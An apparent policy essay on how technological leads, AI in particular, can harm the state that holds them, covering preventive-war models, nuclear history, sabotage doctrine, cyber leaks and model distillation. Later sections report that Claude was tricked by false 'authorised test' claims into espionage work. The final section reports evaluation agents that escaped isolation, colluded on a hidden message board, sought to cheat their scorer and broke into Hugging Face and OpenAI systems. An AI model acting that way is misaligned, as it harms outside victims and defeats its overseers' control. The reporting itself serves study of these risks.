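(1 − p − c)/(1 − δ)

If it waits, the most the leader can do is hand over the whole good this year. From next year on, the leader needs to offer only what the rival could then get by fighting, which is less. Waiting is therefore worth at most

1 + δ(1 − p − Δ − c)/(1 − δ)

The rival prefers war now when the first amount is larger, which simplifies to

δΔ > (1 − δ)(p + c)

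Suppose a technological leader and its rival are disputing a good worth 10 over time. Each has a 50% chance of winning a war now (p = 0.5), war would cost the rival 20% of the good's value (c = 0.2), and the discount factor is 0.9 (δ = 0.9). If the technology will raise the leader's chance of winning to 60%, the rival fights now, because fighting is worth 3 to it and waiting is worth at most 2.8. A shift of about 8 percentage points would be enough to make it fight. If the war costs the leader as much as the rival, each can expect 3, and the war destroys the other 4.

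A credible promise would prevent the fighting. The leader could hand over the good this year and then give the rival 0.23 a year for ever, instead of the 0.2 it would otherwise offer. The rival would get slightly more than 3 and the leader almost 7. But once the leader is stronger, nothing stops it from cutting the rival's share back to 0.2, and the rival knows this. They fight because the leader cannot commit to giving an extra 0.03 a year. A treaty enforced by an outside power would solve the problem, as would any arrangement that stopped the leader from exploiting its new strength.

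The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If the same rise of 0.1 came in two yearly steps of 0.05, the leader could compensate the rival for each step and there would be no war. Raising the cost of war, c, from 0.2 to 0.3 only raises the shift needed to cause war from 0.08 to 0.09. But at 0.4, no shift is large enough to make war worthwhile for the rival, because its expected gain from fighting, given its chance of losing, would be no more than the single year's good the leader can give it.

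The model assumes that both sides know all these numbers, that the leader can hand over the good, that a war settles the matter permanently, and that the rival can choose only war or peace. The losses from a nuclear war would surely exceed 0.4 on this scale, so the model implies that a nuclear-armed rival would rather submit than start one. That implication fails if the rival considers submission worse than merely losing the good, or if it has an option that would harm it less than war, such as sabotage.

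### The American nuclear monopoly

From July 1945 to August 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. Stalin knew about the project from his spies before the first test, but he could not stop it because his army was fighting Germany and he had no means of attacking laboratories in New Mexico. Once the United States had the bomb, the next large shift in power would come when the Soviet Union built one, so it was the United States that had a reason to strike early, even though it held the lead.

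Some people wanted the United States to use its lead in atomic weapons to stop rivals from building their own. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, wrote in early 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) cites the philosopher Bertrand Russell as a supporter of preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, but Russell usually proposed threatening war unless Moscow accepted international control of atomic energy. President Truman never adopted either idea, and in 1950 the Air Force suspended a general who had boasted to a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites in a week.

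An attack would have been a poor gamble. The United States had nine bombs in 1946 and thirteen in 1947, according to figures its government later declassified, and the Soviet army could have responded by overrunning western Europe. American officials also thought they had more time. In July 1949 the CIA gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, and the Soviet Union tested one the following month. Many Americans also thought an unprovoked attack would be wrong, a factor the model leaves out.

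In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier appointed by Truman, offered the United Nations a plan to end the American monopoly on atomic bombs. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mines, and no state could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. Moscow wanted the bombs destroyed first and inspections later. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further.

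Both governments faced the commitment problem. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors and stopped its own work while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have disarmed with no way to check whether others were arming. Stalin may well have wanted a bomb regardless of the terms, but even a more trusting Soviet leader would have had reason to refuse Baruch's plan.

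The monopoly on the atomic bomb did little to help the United States intimidate the Soviet Union. Secretary of State James Byrnes hoped the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with, but the Soviet foreign minister, Molotov, conceded nothing at a conference in London in September 1945. Communists took over Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June Stalin blockaded West Berlin. David Holloway argues in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that Stalin became more stubborn to show that he was not afraid. But Soviet forces did not shoot down the aircraft supplying Berlin. The bomb also let the United States send most of its soldiers home and still promise to defend western Europe.

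The Soviet bomb programme fits the security dilemma well. On 20 August 1945, eleven days after the bombing of Nagasaki, Stalin set up a committee under his police chief, Lavrenti Beria, to build a bomb at almost any cost. The programme copied an American design that the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed to Moscow. The Soviet Union had run a small project since 1943 and would probably have built a bomb eventually, so the American monopoly explains the urgency of the work more than the bomb itself.

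The American nuclear lead gives only modest support to the claim that possessing an advanced technology can weaken a state. It did frighten the Soviet Union into a huge effort to catch up, and within about fifteen years Soviet missiles could reach American cities. But the Soviet Union might have built the bomb even if the United States never had. Neither side started a preventive war. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not do so, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

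### The trap in racing to superintelligence

Superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks, could in theory cause a larger shift in power than the atomic bomb did. In 2024 a commission advising the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, the step before superintelligence. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that anyone who accepts the case for a race to superintelligence should oppose the race.

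Advocates of an American project to build superintelligence assume that it would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. For the advantage to be decisive, AI would have to improve too fast for other states to catch up, and it would have to defeat their nuclear deterrents. In the model's terms, Δ would be both very large and very sudden. If these assumptions hold, China and Russia would have a strong reason to stop the American project before it was finished. They might risk a limited attack on data centres and chip factories, hoping that the United States would not respond with nuclear weapons.

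Katzke and Futerman consider three ways a race to superintelligence might avoid provoking an attack. The rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then they would not be racing either. The United States might try to hide its project, but others could observe the enormous data centres and power supplies it would need. Or China might think it had a good chance of winning, and so prefer racing to attacking. That would require a very close race, in which the United States had no time to spare for safety.

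Better security would not solve the problem. If China can steal the American research, it can keep up cheaply and the lead is worth little. If it cannot, it has more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman add that even a winner could lose control of its system, or fall under the control of the few people who run it.

They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read in the usual order, their table gives the 2 to the state that holds back, but then holding back would always be best and there would be no dilemma.)

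With these payoffs, holding back makes sense even for a state that has little trust in its rival. If r is the chance that the other state holds back, holding back is worth 10r on average and racing is worth 2r + (1 − r). Holding back is therefore better if r is above about 11%. But this threshold depends on the payoff of 2 for winning alone. If that payoff were 9, a state would need to be more than 50% confident that the other would hold back. If it were above 10, the state would race whatever it expected the other to do. Advocates of a race probably put it above 10, because they expect to control the system and never to fear the loser again.

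Another example shows how a government might decide to race despite the danger. The government sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if the government does not. If it considers both outcomes equally disastrous, it builds. An agreement with inspections would change its mind if it brought the chance of China building superintelligence below 10%, so the inspections would not have to be perfect.

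Katzke and Futerman think that inspectors could distinguish a superintelligence project from civilian AI by the size of its data centres. This is harder to believe because frontier developers use the largest data centres to train commercial models for millions of customers. Katzke and Futerman concede that inspection would also become harder if developers could spread training over many sites. Still, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to argue that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

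### Sabotage in place of war

*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that if one state tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, for fear that it would either succeed or get out of control. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and claim that it already describes the relationship between the AI superpowers. They expect sabotage, rather than a voluntary moratorium, to restrain states, because armies want the capabilities a moratorium would forbid and nobody could verify that they had stopped.

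A rival would start with espionage. It could then use insiders or hackers to corrupt training data or secretly damage a model, and if that failed, openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply. Missiles would be a last resort. Hendrycks and colleagues think defence is impractical. Burying a data centre would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars, and the data centre would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees.

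The paper proposes that states keep this vulnerability on purpose, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1972 when they limited missile defences. States would agree to leave data centres unfortified, build them far from cities, and make clear in advance which acts would provoke which responses. They would also accept inspections, so that rivals could leave ordinary AI services alone. On this view, an American lead is acceptable but a bid for a monopoly is too dangerous. The paper also recommends export controls on chips and more chipmaking in the United States.

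The comparison with nuclear deterrence is partly misleading. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, but under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) a state has to attack first, while its rival is only building something. The rival may treat a ruined data centre as an act of war and respond in kind, so sabotage is less destructive than war only if the rival does not retaliate.

### Doubts about the danger

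Rivals may fail to notice a shift in power. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a regime of sabotage is stable only if each side can see the other's projects as well as disable them. Cold War governments could count missiles from satellites, but AI is much harder to measure. Rendall and colleagues point out that current tests of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Segal observes in *The AI Balance of Power* that much of the knowledge is also held inside companies. A rival could therefore miss the decisive project or attack a harmless one.

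Sabotage might also achieve little. The Stuxnet computer worm, which Hendrycks and colleagues use as an example, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran soon had more than before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists American cyber sabotage of North Korea's nuclear programme as another precedent, but North Korea has nuclear weapons. A delay of months could matter more in a fast race, but a developer with a copy of its model elsewhere might lose only days. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that better defences would make matters worse, because a rival that could no longer stop a project with hackers or insiders could threaten it only with missiles.

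The largest doubt is whether any government believes that the first state to build superintelligence would dominate the rest. Segal writes that superintelligence "is not a given". Rendall and colleagues report that Fearon, whose work underlies the preventive-war model, thinks even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures protecting nuclear forces. They reply that unfounded fears can still make states quick to attack in a crisis. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which players who were losing an AI race regularly went to war. But a technology that would transform the world was part of the game, so the results cannot show whether real leaders expect one.

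Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and its handling of American chips supports that judgment. In November 2026, Beijing was keeping an estimated 600,000 Nvidia processors out of the mainland. A government that expected the contest to end within two or three years would probably have let them in. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. If he is right, China is in a position where Katzke and Futerman would expect a rival to prefer racing to attacking. A larger American lead could then be more dangerous than the present one.

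A frightened rival could also build more nuclear weapons or let computers decide when to launch them. Rendall and colleagues think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, citing the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. Either response would put the leader in greater danger even without an attack, so the absence of preventive war does not prove that a lead is safe.

### Cai on rivals who need each other

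In her 2025 article, Cai disagrees with the idea that AI makes a clash likely. The political scientist Graham Allison popularised the phrase "Thucydides trap" for the danger of war when a rising state threatens to displace a dominant one, as Athens once alarmed Sparta. Cai accepts that AI strengthens the trap because it can shift power within a few years, its workings are opaque, and it has both civilian and military uses. Americans fear that their lead will soon disappear, while the Chinese fear that controls will lock them out permanently. She also says that AI makes striking first more attractive, because an attack could cripple the other side's communications before it responds.

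But Cai argues that other effects of AI hold the rivals back. The supply chain is so international that a conflict would harm both countries, since China needs American chip designs and American companies want the Chinese market. Some risks, such as losing control of an AI system, threaten both countries, which is why they signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023. Researchers also share code, tests and papers across borders, so each country can see more of what the other is doing. Cai calls the result symbiotic competition ("Symbiotic Rivalry" in her own English).

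Trade alone does not reliably prevent war. Britain and Germany were important trading partners when they went to war in 1914. In the model, trade increases what both sides would lose by fighting, but this makes little difference until the losses are large enough to rule war out. The Bletchley Declaration is not binding, so signing it required little of either government. Shared research helps rivals see each other's work, but it reveals least about closed frontier models, where a sudden shift would occur.

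Cai's argument also raises a problem for American export controls. If interlocking supply chains restrain China, the controls weaken that restraint by pushing Chinese companies towards domestic suppliers. The controls are meant to preserve or widen the American lead, so they could make that lead more dangerous to hold by increasing the shift that China fears while reducing what it would lose in a conflict. The two countries would still depend on each other for years, though, because China does not yet make enough chips for itself.

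### The US–China AI dialogue

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Washington in September 2026. Their negotiators had already discussed it during trade talks, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where the Chinese one uses "AI". InfoCom, a Greek technology site, noted that the White House did not say when the channel would start or define which incidents it would cover.

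Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the plans in a speech in New York in November. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes him as expecting the United States and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". If they did, each might judge the other's progress a little better.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, whose account is reported in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), they agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that it should not act autonomously in major military operations. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, said only that Xi had called for joint work to keep AI under human control. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement included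 the agreement. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi had affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers more weapons, but it is easier to deny because the White House put the earlier one in writing.

By late November, neither government appears to have announced a formal session of the dialogue or a working incident channel. Bessent also said the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China.

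The incident channel could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, a practical concern since American AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026. It would not help with the commitment problem, because a warning about an accident does not show how the leader will use its strength later. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to tell each other about.

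## How dependence, leaks and copying turn a lead against its holder

A state's own technology can harm it even if no rival fears its lead. Its army may come to rely on networks that an enemy can break. Its spies may lose control of the tools they build, and competitors may copy its AI companies' models. These dangers relate mainly to the claim that having a technological lead makes a state less secure.

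### Dependence and the temptation to strike first

Linking an army's weapons by computer network helps it fight better but also gives an enemy more to attack. In *Digitally-Enabled Warfare* (2016), the American political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider calls this the capability–vulnerability paradox. She classifies armies by what happens when their networks fail. A digitally independent army barely uses networks. A digitally enabled army uses them but can still fight without them, while a digitally dependent army can't because it has given up the older methods. At the time, she thought that few states, if any, were fully dependent, but that the United States, Britain and increasingly China were moving that way.

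One of her examples is the SA-3, a Soviet-designed air-defence missile. Its advertised chance of destroying a target is 50% with the original analogue radar and 72% to 99% with a digital one. The digital radar also receives targets from headquarters, and its operators need less training. But an enemy can attack its software or its network, and operators who know only the screen may not notice when it shows them something false. In 2007 Syria's air defences did not react when Israeli aircraft crossed its airspace, perhaps because Israel had disabled them with a cyber attack.

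In a crisis, the stronger state's dependence on its network can tempt both sides to strike first. The weaker state expects to lose if the network works, so it wants to cripple it at the outset. The stronger state knows this and would fight badly without the network, so it has a reason to destroy the weaker state's means of attack first, even though it would easily win a war in which its systems kept working.

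Schneider's historical parallel is oil. Engines made navies more powerful but also dependent on fuel, and the American oil embargo of 1941 played a large part in Japan's decision to attack Pearl Harbor. The parallel supports Cai's argument at least as well as Schneider's, because Japan had relied on the United States for roughly 80% of its oil and attacked after the United States used that chokepoint.

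Jason Healey and Robert Jervis argue in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) that cyber capabilities can either escalate a conflict or help contain it. In calmer times, a government can respond by breaking into a network instead of using force. When war already looks likely, the same ability encourages it to attack early. In February 2022, about an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems run by the American company Viasat, whose service the Ukrainian army used. This fits the idea that networks are an obvious first target, but Moscow had already decided on the war. Ukraine soon received Starlink terminals to replace what it had lost.

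Schneider recommends keeping manual backups, training soldiers to fight without data links, and planning campaigns that can survive the loss of the network. These measures cost money and make the army somewhat less effective while the network works. She notes that in 2016 the American nuclear command system still used floppy disks, which made it inefficient but hard to hack. In her view, a state cannot combine the highest capability with low vulnerability using current technology, so the most stable choice is to avoid depending on it fully.

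The danger comes from relying on a technology, which a state can do without leading in it. But if Ding is right that countries gain power from AI by spreading it through ordinary workplaces, then gaining that power also makes them more vulnerable.

### How American strengths help attackers

In *Strengths Become Vulnerabilities* (2018), Jack Goldsmith and Stuart Russell extend the argument from armies to American society. Goldsmith is a law professor at Harvard, and Russell was a British official visiting the university (not the computer scientist of the same name). They argue that the United States is at a disadvantage in "soft" cyber operations, such as espionage, propaganda, the publication of stolen emails and low-level disruption. They attribute this to six features of the country: the economic dominance of its companies, its digital connectedness, free and open society, transparent government,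 commitment to the rule of law, and scepticism about regulation.

Because the United States leads in technology, its companies own more secrets worth stealing than Chinese companies do, so commercial theft hurts it more. Washington also cannot easily retaliate in kind, because the government owns few companies and has no principled way to decide whether Apple or Google should get a secret stolen from a Chinese competitor.

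Greater reliance on computer networks gives attackers more targets. North Korea has so few computer systems that American hackers can do little there, but the hack of Sony attributed to North Korea cost the company up to $35 million. When Iran disrupted the websites of American banks in 2012, the National Security Council prepared to retaliate. According to James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, it dropped the plan after Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner argued that the banks could not withstand Iran's response. Goldsmith and Russell add that Washington may also have wanted to protect its nuclear talks with Iran. If Clapper is right, the vulnerability of its banks kept the United States from using cyber forces much stronger than Iran's, so it lost power as well as security.

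Goldsmith and Russell do not claim that these disadvantages outweigh the benefits of digital technology. Several of their six features, such as free speech and the rule of law, would also expose a small democracy with no technological lead. China has become more exposed since they wrote, because its companies now have more secrets to lose. In a 2018 interview for Conversations with Bill Kristol, Goldsmith said defence had not yet caught up with attack, though some people speculated that AI would help by finding and repairing flaws.

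### The theft of EternalBlue

Governments also lose tools they meant to keep. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, found a flaw in Microsoft Windows and wrote a program called EternalBlue to exploit it. *The Washington Post* reported in 2017 that the agency had used the program for more than five years to gather a great deal of intelligence. Telling Microsoft about the flaw would have protected American computers but ended the spying. The NSA warned the company only after learning that EternalBlue had been stolen. Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017, and a month later a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the program online.

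In May 2017, hackers whom the American and British governments linked to North Korea used EternalBlue, a leaked hacking tool developed by the US National Security Agency, to spread WannaCry, which locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanded a ransom. The English health service cancelled some 19,000 appointments, and the British government put the cost to the service at £92 million. Estimates of the worldwide losses range from a few hundred million dollars to $4 billion.

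In June, Russian military intelligence used EternalBlue and another stolen NSA tool in NotPetya, which wiped computers in Ukraine and then spread to companies around the world. The White House estimated the damage at $10 billion. The American drugmaker Merck lost about $870 million and the American delivery company FedEx about $400 million, together about an eighth of the total.

NotPetya is one of the clearest cases of an advanced capability harming the state that developed it, but the NSA's tools were only part of the cause. Many victims had not installed Microsoft's fix, and NotPetya could also use stolen passwords to spread to computers that had. Someone else might also have found the flaw. Outsiders cannot tell whether the United States lost on balance, because the value of five years of intelligence is secret.

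Using a hacking tool can also let the target copy it. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese group had been using versions of NSA tools by March 2016, a year before the Shadow Brokers published them. Symantec thought the group might have reconstructed the tools after observing an American attack.

### Salt Typhoon and the wiretap systems

Since 1994, American law has required telephone companies to build their networks so that police with a court order can listen in. In October 2024 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese hackers known as Salt Typhoon had broken into several carriers and reached these wiretap systems. The FBI confirmed the next month that the hackers had copied some information covered by court orders. Beijing could use a list of the people the United States was tapping to learn which of its spies had been discovered.

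By December the White House had counted nine American carriers among the victims. News reports said the hackers had obtained records of who had contacted whom, and when, for more than a million people. Officials thought the hackers had intercepted the calls and texts of probably fewer than 100 people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers' targets included phones used by Donald Trump and JD Vance. In August 2025 the FBI said the campaign had reached at least 200 American organisations and 80 countries. The government has published no estimate of the financial cost, and the lost secrets would be hard to value. China denies involvement.

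After the intrusion, American officials advised people to use encrypted messaging, which the FBI had complained about for years because it defeats wiretaps. The intrusion reversed what Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, since anyone who breaks into a point built for watching others can use it too. But the United States was exposed because it had built a central place to listen, and would have been exposed without any technological lead. Most rich countries require wiretap systems, and in 2004 and 2005 intruders used the one in Vodafone's Greek network to tap about 100 phones, including the prime minister's.

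### Stealing a model or learning from its answers

AI models are easier to steal than most advanced technology. A thief with the plans for an ASML lithography machine would still have to build one, but a model's weights, the numbers set during training, are the finished product. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up about a terabyte and fit on a portable drive, though the thief would need expensive chips to run the model.

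*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, described 38 ways to steal a model's weights and concluded that no company could yet protect its weights from the most capable states. In 2023 the weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked about a week after the company began sharing them with selected researchers. There appears to be no public proof that a foreign government has stolen a frontier model's weights, but a successful theft could stay secret for years.

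Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another and requires no break-in. A developer asks a strong model many questions and trains a weaker one to give the same answers. This works especially well when the answers include the reasoning, because the strong model has already found lines of reasoning that succeed.

DeepSeek demonstrated the effect in January 2025 with its own model, R1. It trained a smaller Alibaba model on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. This distillation transferred much of R1's ability to the smaller model, which scored 73% on a difficult mathematics competition, compared with 80% for R1 and 47% for a similar model that had learned by trial and error.

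American companies accuse Chinese ones of distilling their models without permission. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of these exchanges and DeepSeek for about 150,000.

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI supported the accusation in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the accused and calls distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. It also claims that distillation greatly shortens development and cuts its cost, and that the Chinese government probably knew the companies were doing it.

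Outsiders can hardly check any of this, because only the American developer has the records of the exchanges and only the Chinese developer knows what it trained on. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures do not measure how much distillation matters to Chinese AI as a whole. DeepSeek's experiment makes a large effect plausible, since 16 million exchanges is twenty times the number it used, but the experiment does not show what these companies gained.

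The American developers who accuse Chinese firms of copying also have something to gain. *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) reports that Anthropic used its findings to argue for chip export controls, on the grounds that distilling at scale takes advanced chips. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* notes that American developers are themselves accused of training on other people's work without permission.

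China rejects the claims and has threatened countermeasures if Washington uses them to hold China back, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The article also mentions a report that Thinking Machines, an American start-up, used other models, including one of Moonshot's, to generate early training data for one of its own.

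Distillation is hard to stop because developers earn money by selling answers, and competitors can train their own models on those answers. Blocking suspicious accounts is only a partial defense because foreign developers also buy records of conversations from legitimate accounts, according to Tom's Hardware. A developer can protect a model by keeping it off the market, but it then loses most of the revenue that would pay for the next one.

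The time Chinese developers take to match restricted models could indicate how much distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, helps them. They can query a model on general sale far more easily than a restricted one such as Mythos. If they take much longer to match restricted models than comparable models on general sale, distillation probably explains part of their usual speed.

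### Spies who used Claude

A rival can also use the leader's model without copying it. Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a small number of them. Its operators told Claude they worked for a security firm doing authorised tests, and divided the work into tasks that looked harmless.

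Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made a few important decisions. Some of Claude's output was false, including passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic closed the operators' accounts and warned the victims. China denied involvement, and some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for others to verify its claims.

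Chinese hackers used Claude even though Anthropic does not offer it in China. The company could at least see what they were doing and cut them off, which it could not have done if they had been running an equally capable open-weight model on their own computers.

### How far behind the open-weight models are

Using an index of general capability, Epoch AI found in May that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in the first part of 2026. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag in hacking at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months AISI had measured through most of 2025.

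AISI gave the models 70 short tasks and also had them attack simulated company networks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, did as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. In the longer network attacks, it got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results are weaker evidence of how the models would do against well-protected companies.

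In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that the newer GLM-5.3 lagged by six to seven months in hacking. That is longer than its general figure, but its tests differ too much from AISI's to show whether the hacking lag has grown.

These measurements may understate the gap in practical use. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared GLM-5.2 with American models on public and private tests. GLM-5.2 scored 75% on a well-known public set of programming problems, close to the 81% of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 42%, while GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can train on public problems, even by accident, so the private result is probably a better guide to how the models perform on new work.

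Businesses may not need the best model, though. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) think GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that companies pay Anthropic for. By contrast, they say nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in 2025.

An attacker may also prefer a slightly weaker model that rarely refuses. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's hacking tasks, but repeating the request a few times was enough to get it to comply. A long simulated attack cost an estimated $1.19 with V4-Pro and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, although V4-Pro did not get as far. Because V4-Pro's weights are public, users can also remove whatever safeguards it has.

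### What a short lag does to the value of a lead

A short lag leaves the leader less time as the only holder of a new capability and less time to protect itself before others have it. Suppose a model learns to find flaws that nobody knew about. Let F be the cost of developing it, b the value of each month in which only the leader has it, and m the lag in months. Repairing the flaws takes r months, and each month in which others have the capability but the repairs are unfinished costs the leader h. If the repairs take longer than the lag, the lead is worth

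b × m − F − h × (r − m)

In an invented example, the leader gains 10 for each month of the lag (b), loses a fixed 30 (F), and loses another 8 (h) for each month from the end of the lag to the end of month nine (r). With a lag of six months, the lead is worth 60 − 30 − 24 = 6. With a lag of four months, it is worth 40 − 30 − 40 = −30. Each month taken off the lag lowers the lead's value by b + h, or 18.

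This makes leading look worse than it is, because rivals might develop the same capability without the leader's help. The leader should count only the harm that comes sooner because it went first. If it had held back, it would have saved F but might have first encountered the capability in an attack. The leader also keeps developing new models, so it stays ahead of rivals that remain four months behind, as long as it keeps paying for the next discovery.

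### Repairing before others catch up

A head start is worth most to a leader that uses it to repair its own systems. Anthropic's Project Glasswing uses Mythos this way. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that disclosures of software flaws spiked after Mythos appeared, and said this suggested AI was finding flaws at scale. In the example, cutting the repair time from nine months to four would make even a four-month lead worth 10.

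But publishing a fix can show an attacker where the flaw is. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A leader that uses AI to find and fix thousands of flaws may therefore also help attackers who have a weaker model, unless users get the updates quickly.

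Open-weight models also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a French non-profit, thinks this is overstated, because a hospital can't change its methods in a week as a ransomware gang can. Microsoft had released a fix for EternalBlue more than three months before NotPetya struck in June 2017.

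## When developers lose command of their own systems

In 2026 developers also lost command of AI agents with no adversary involved. An agent is a model that carries out a long task by itself, running programs and visiting websites. Several agents broke into other organisations' computers during tasks that did not call for it. By contrast, hackers had to steal EternalBlue before using it against American companies, and the Chinese group that used Claude had to trick it first.

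The 2026 cases are far smaller than the loss of control that Katzke and Futerman feared from an AI race, but most of the known victims were from the developers' own country or its allies. An agent looks wherever it expects to find something useful for its task, which for an American agent probably means American companies and agencies, or allied countries that put a lot of data online.

In September a UN scientific panel defined loss of control as the inability of people to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. In July OpenAI had failed to direct or constrain its agents, although it could still stop them once it noticed what they were doing.

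### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, using a set of 898 problems called ExploitGym. It had turned off many of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, and had tried to cut the agents off from the internet and from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the problems had never been solved by any model, and some were probably impossible. The agents rarely gave up on these problems, and many looked for ways to cheat.

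OpenAI let two researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research read the agents' messages and reasoning. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes about 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They had already found a way to produce the answers, but believed the scorer would reject any answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI's scorer did not check for that, so the attack was unnecessary.

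Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories and obtained passwords for its cloud accounts and internal messaging. They also attacked OpenAI's own network, and on 19 July they gained full control of a research cluster. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, said that OpenAI had lost control of "a big chunk of their own compute infrastructure". By the early hours of 20 July, OpenAI staff were deleting the accounts the agents had created.

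OpenAI could have stopped the agents much earlier. Agents first reached the internet from a training run on 26 May, and an internal team noticed around then. On 27 June an alarm led responders to the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July they found that agents had taken over an internal software server. They repaired it and restarted the tests two days later, and the agents were back on the internet the day after that. Congressman Greg Casar complained in a letter to OpenAI that it had let its evaluations continue after both alarms. He also asked how many times its models had reached the internet without permission, which OpenAI had declined to say.

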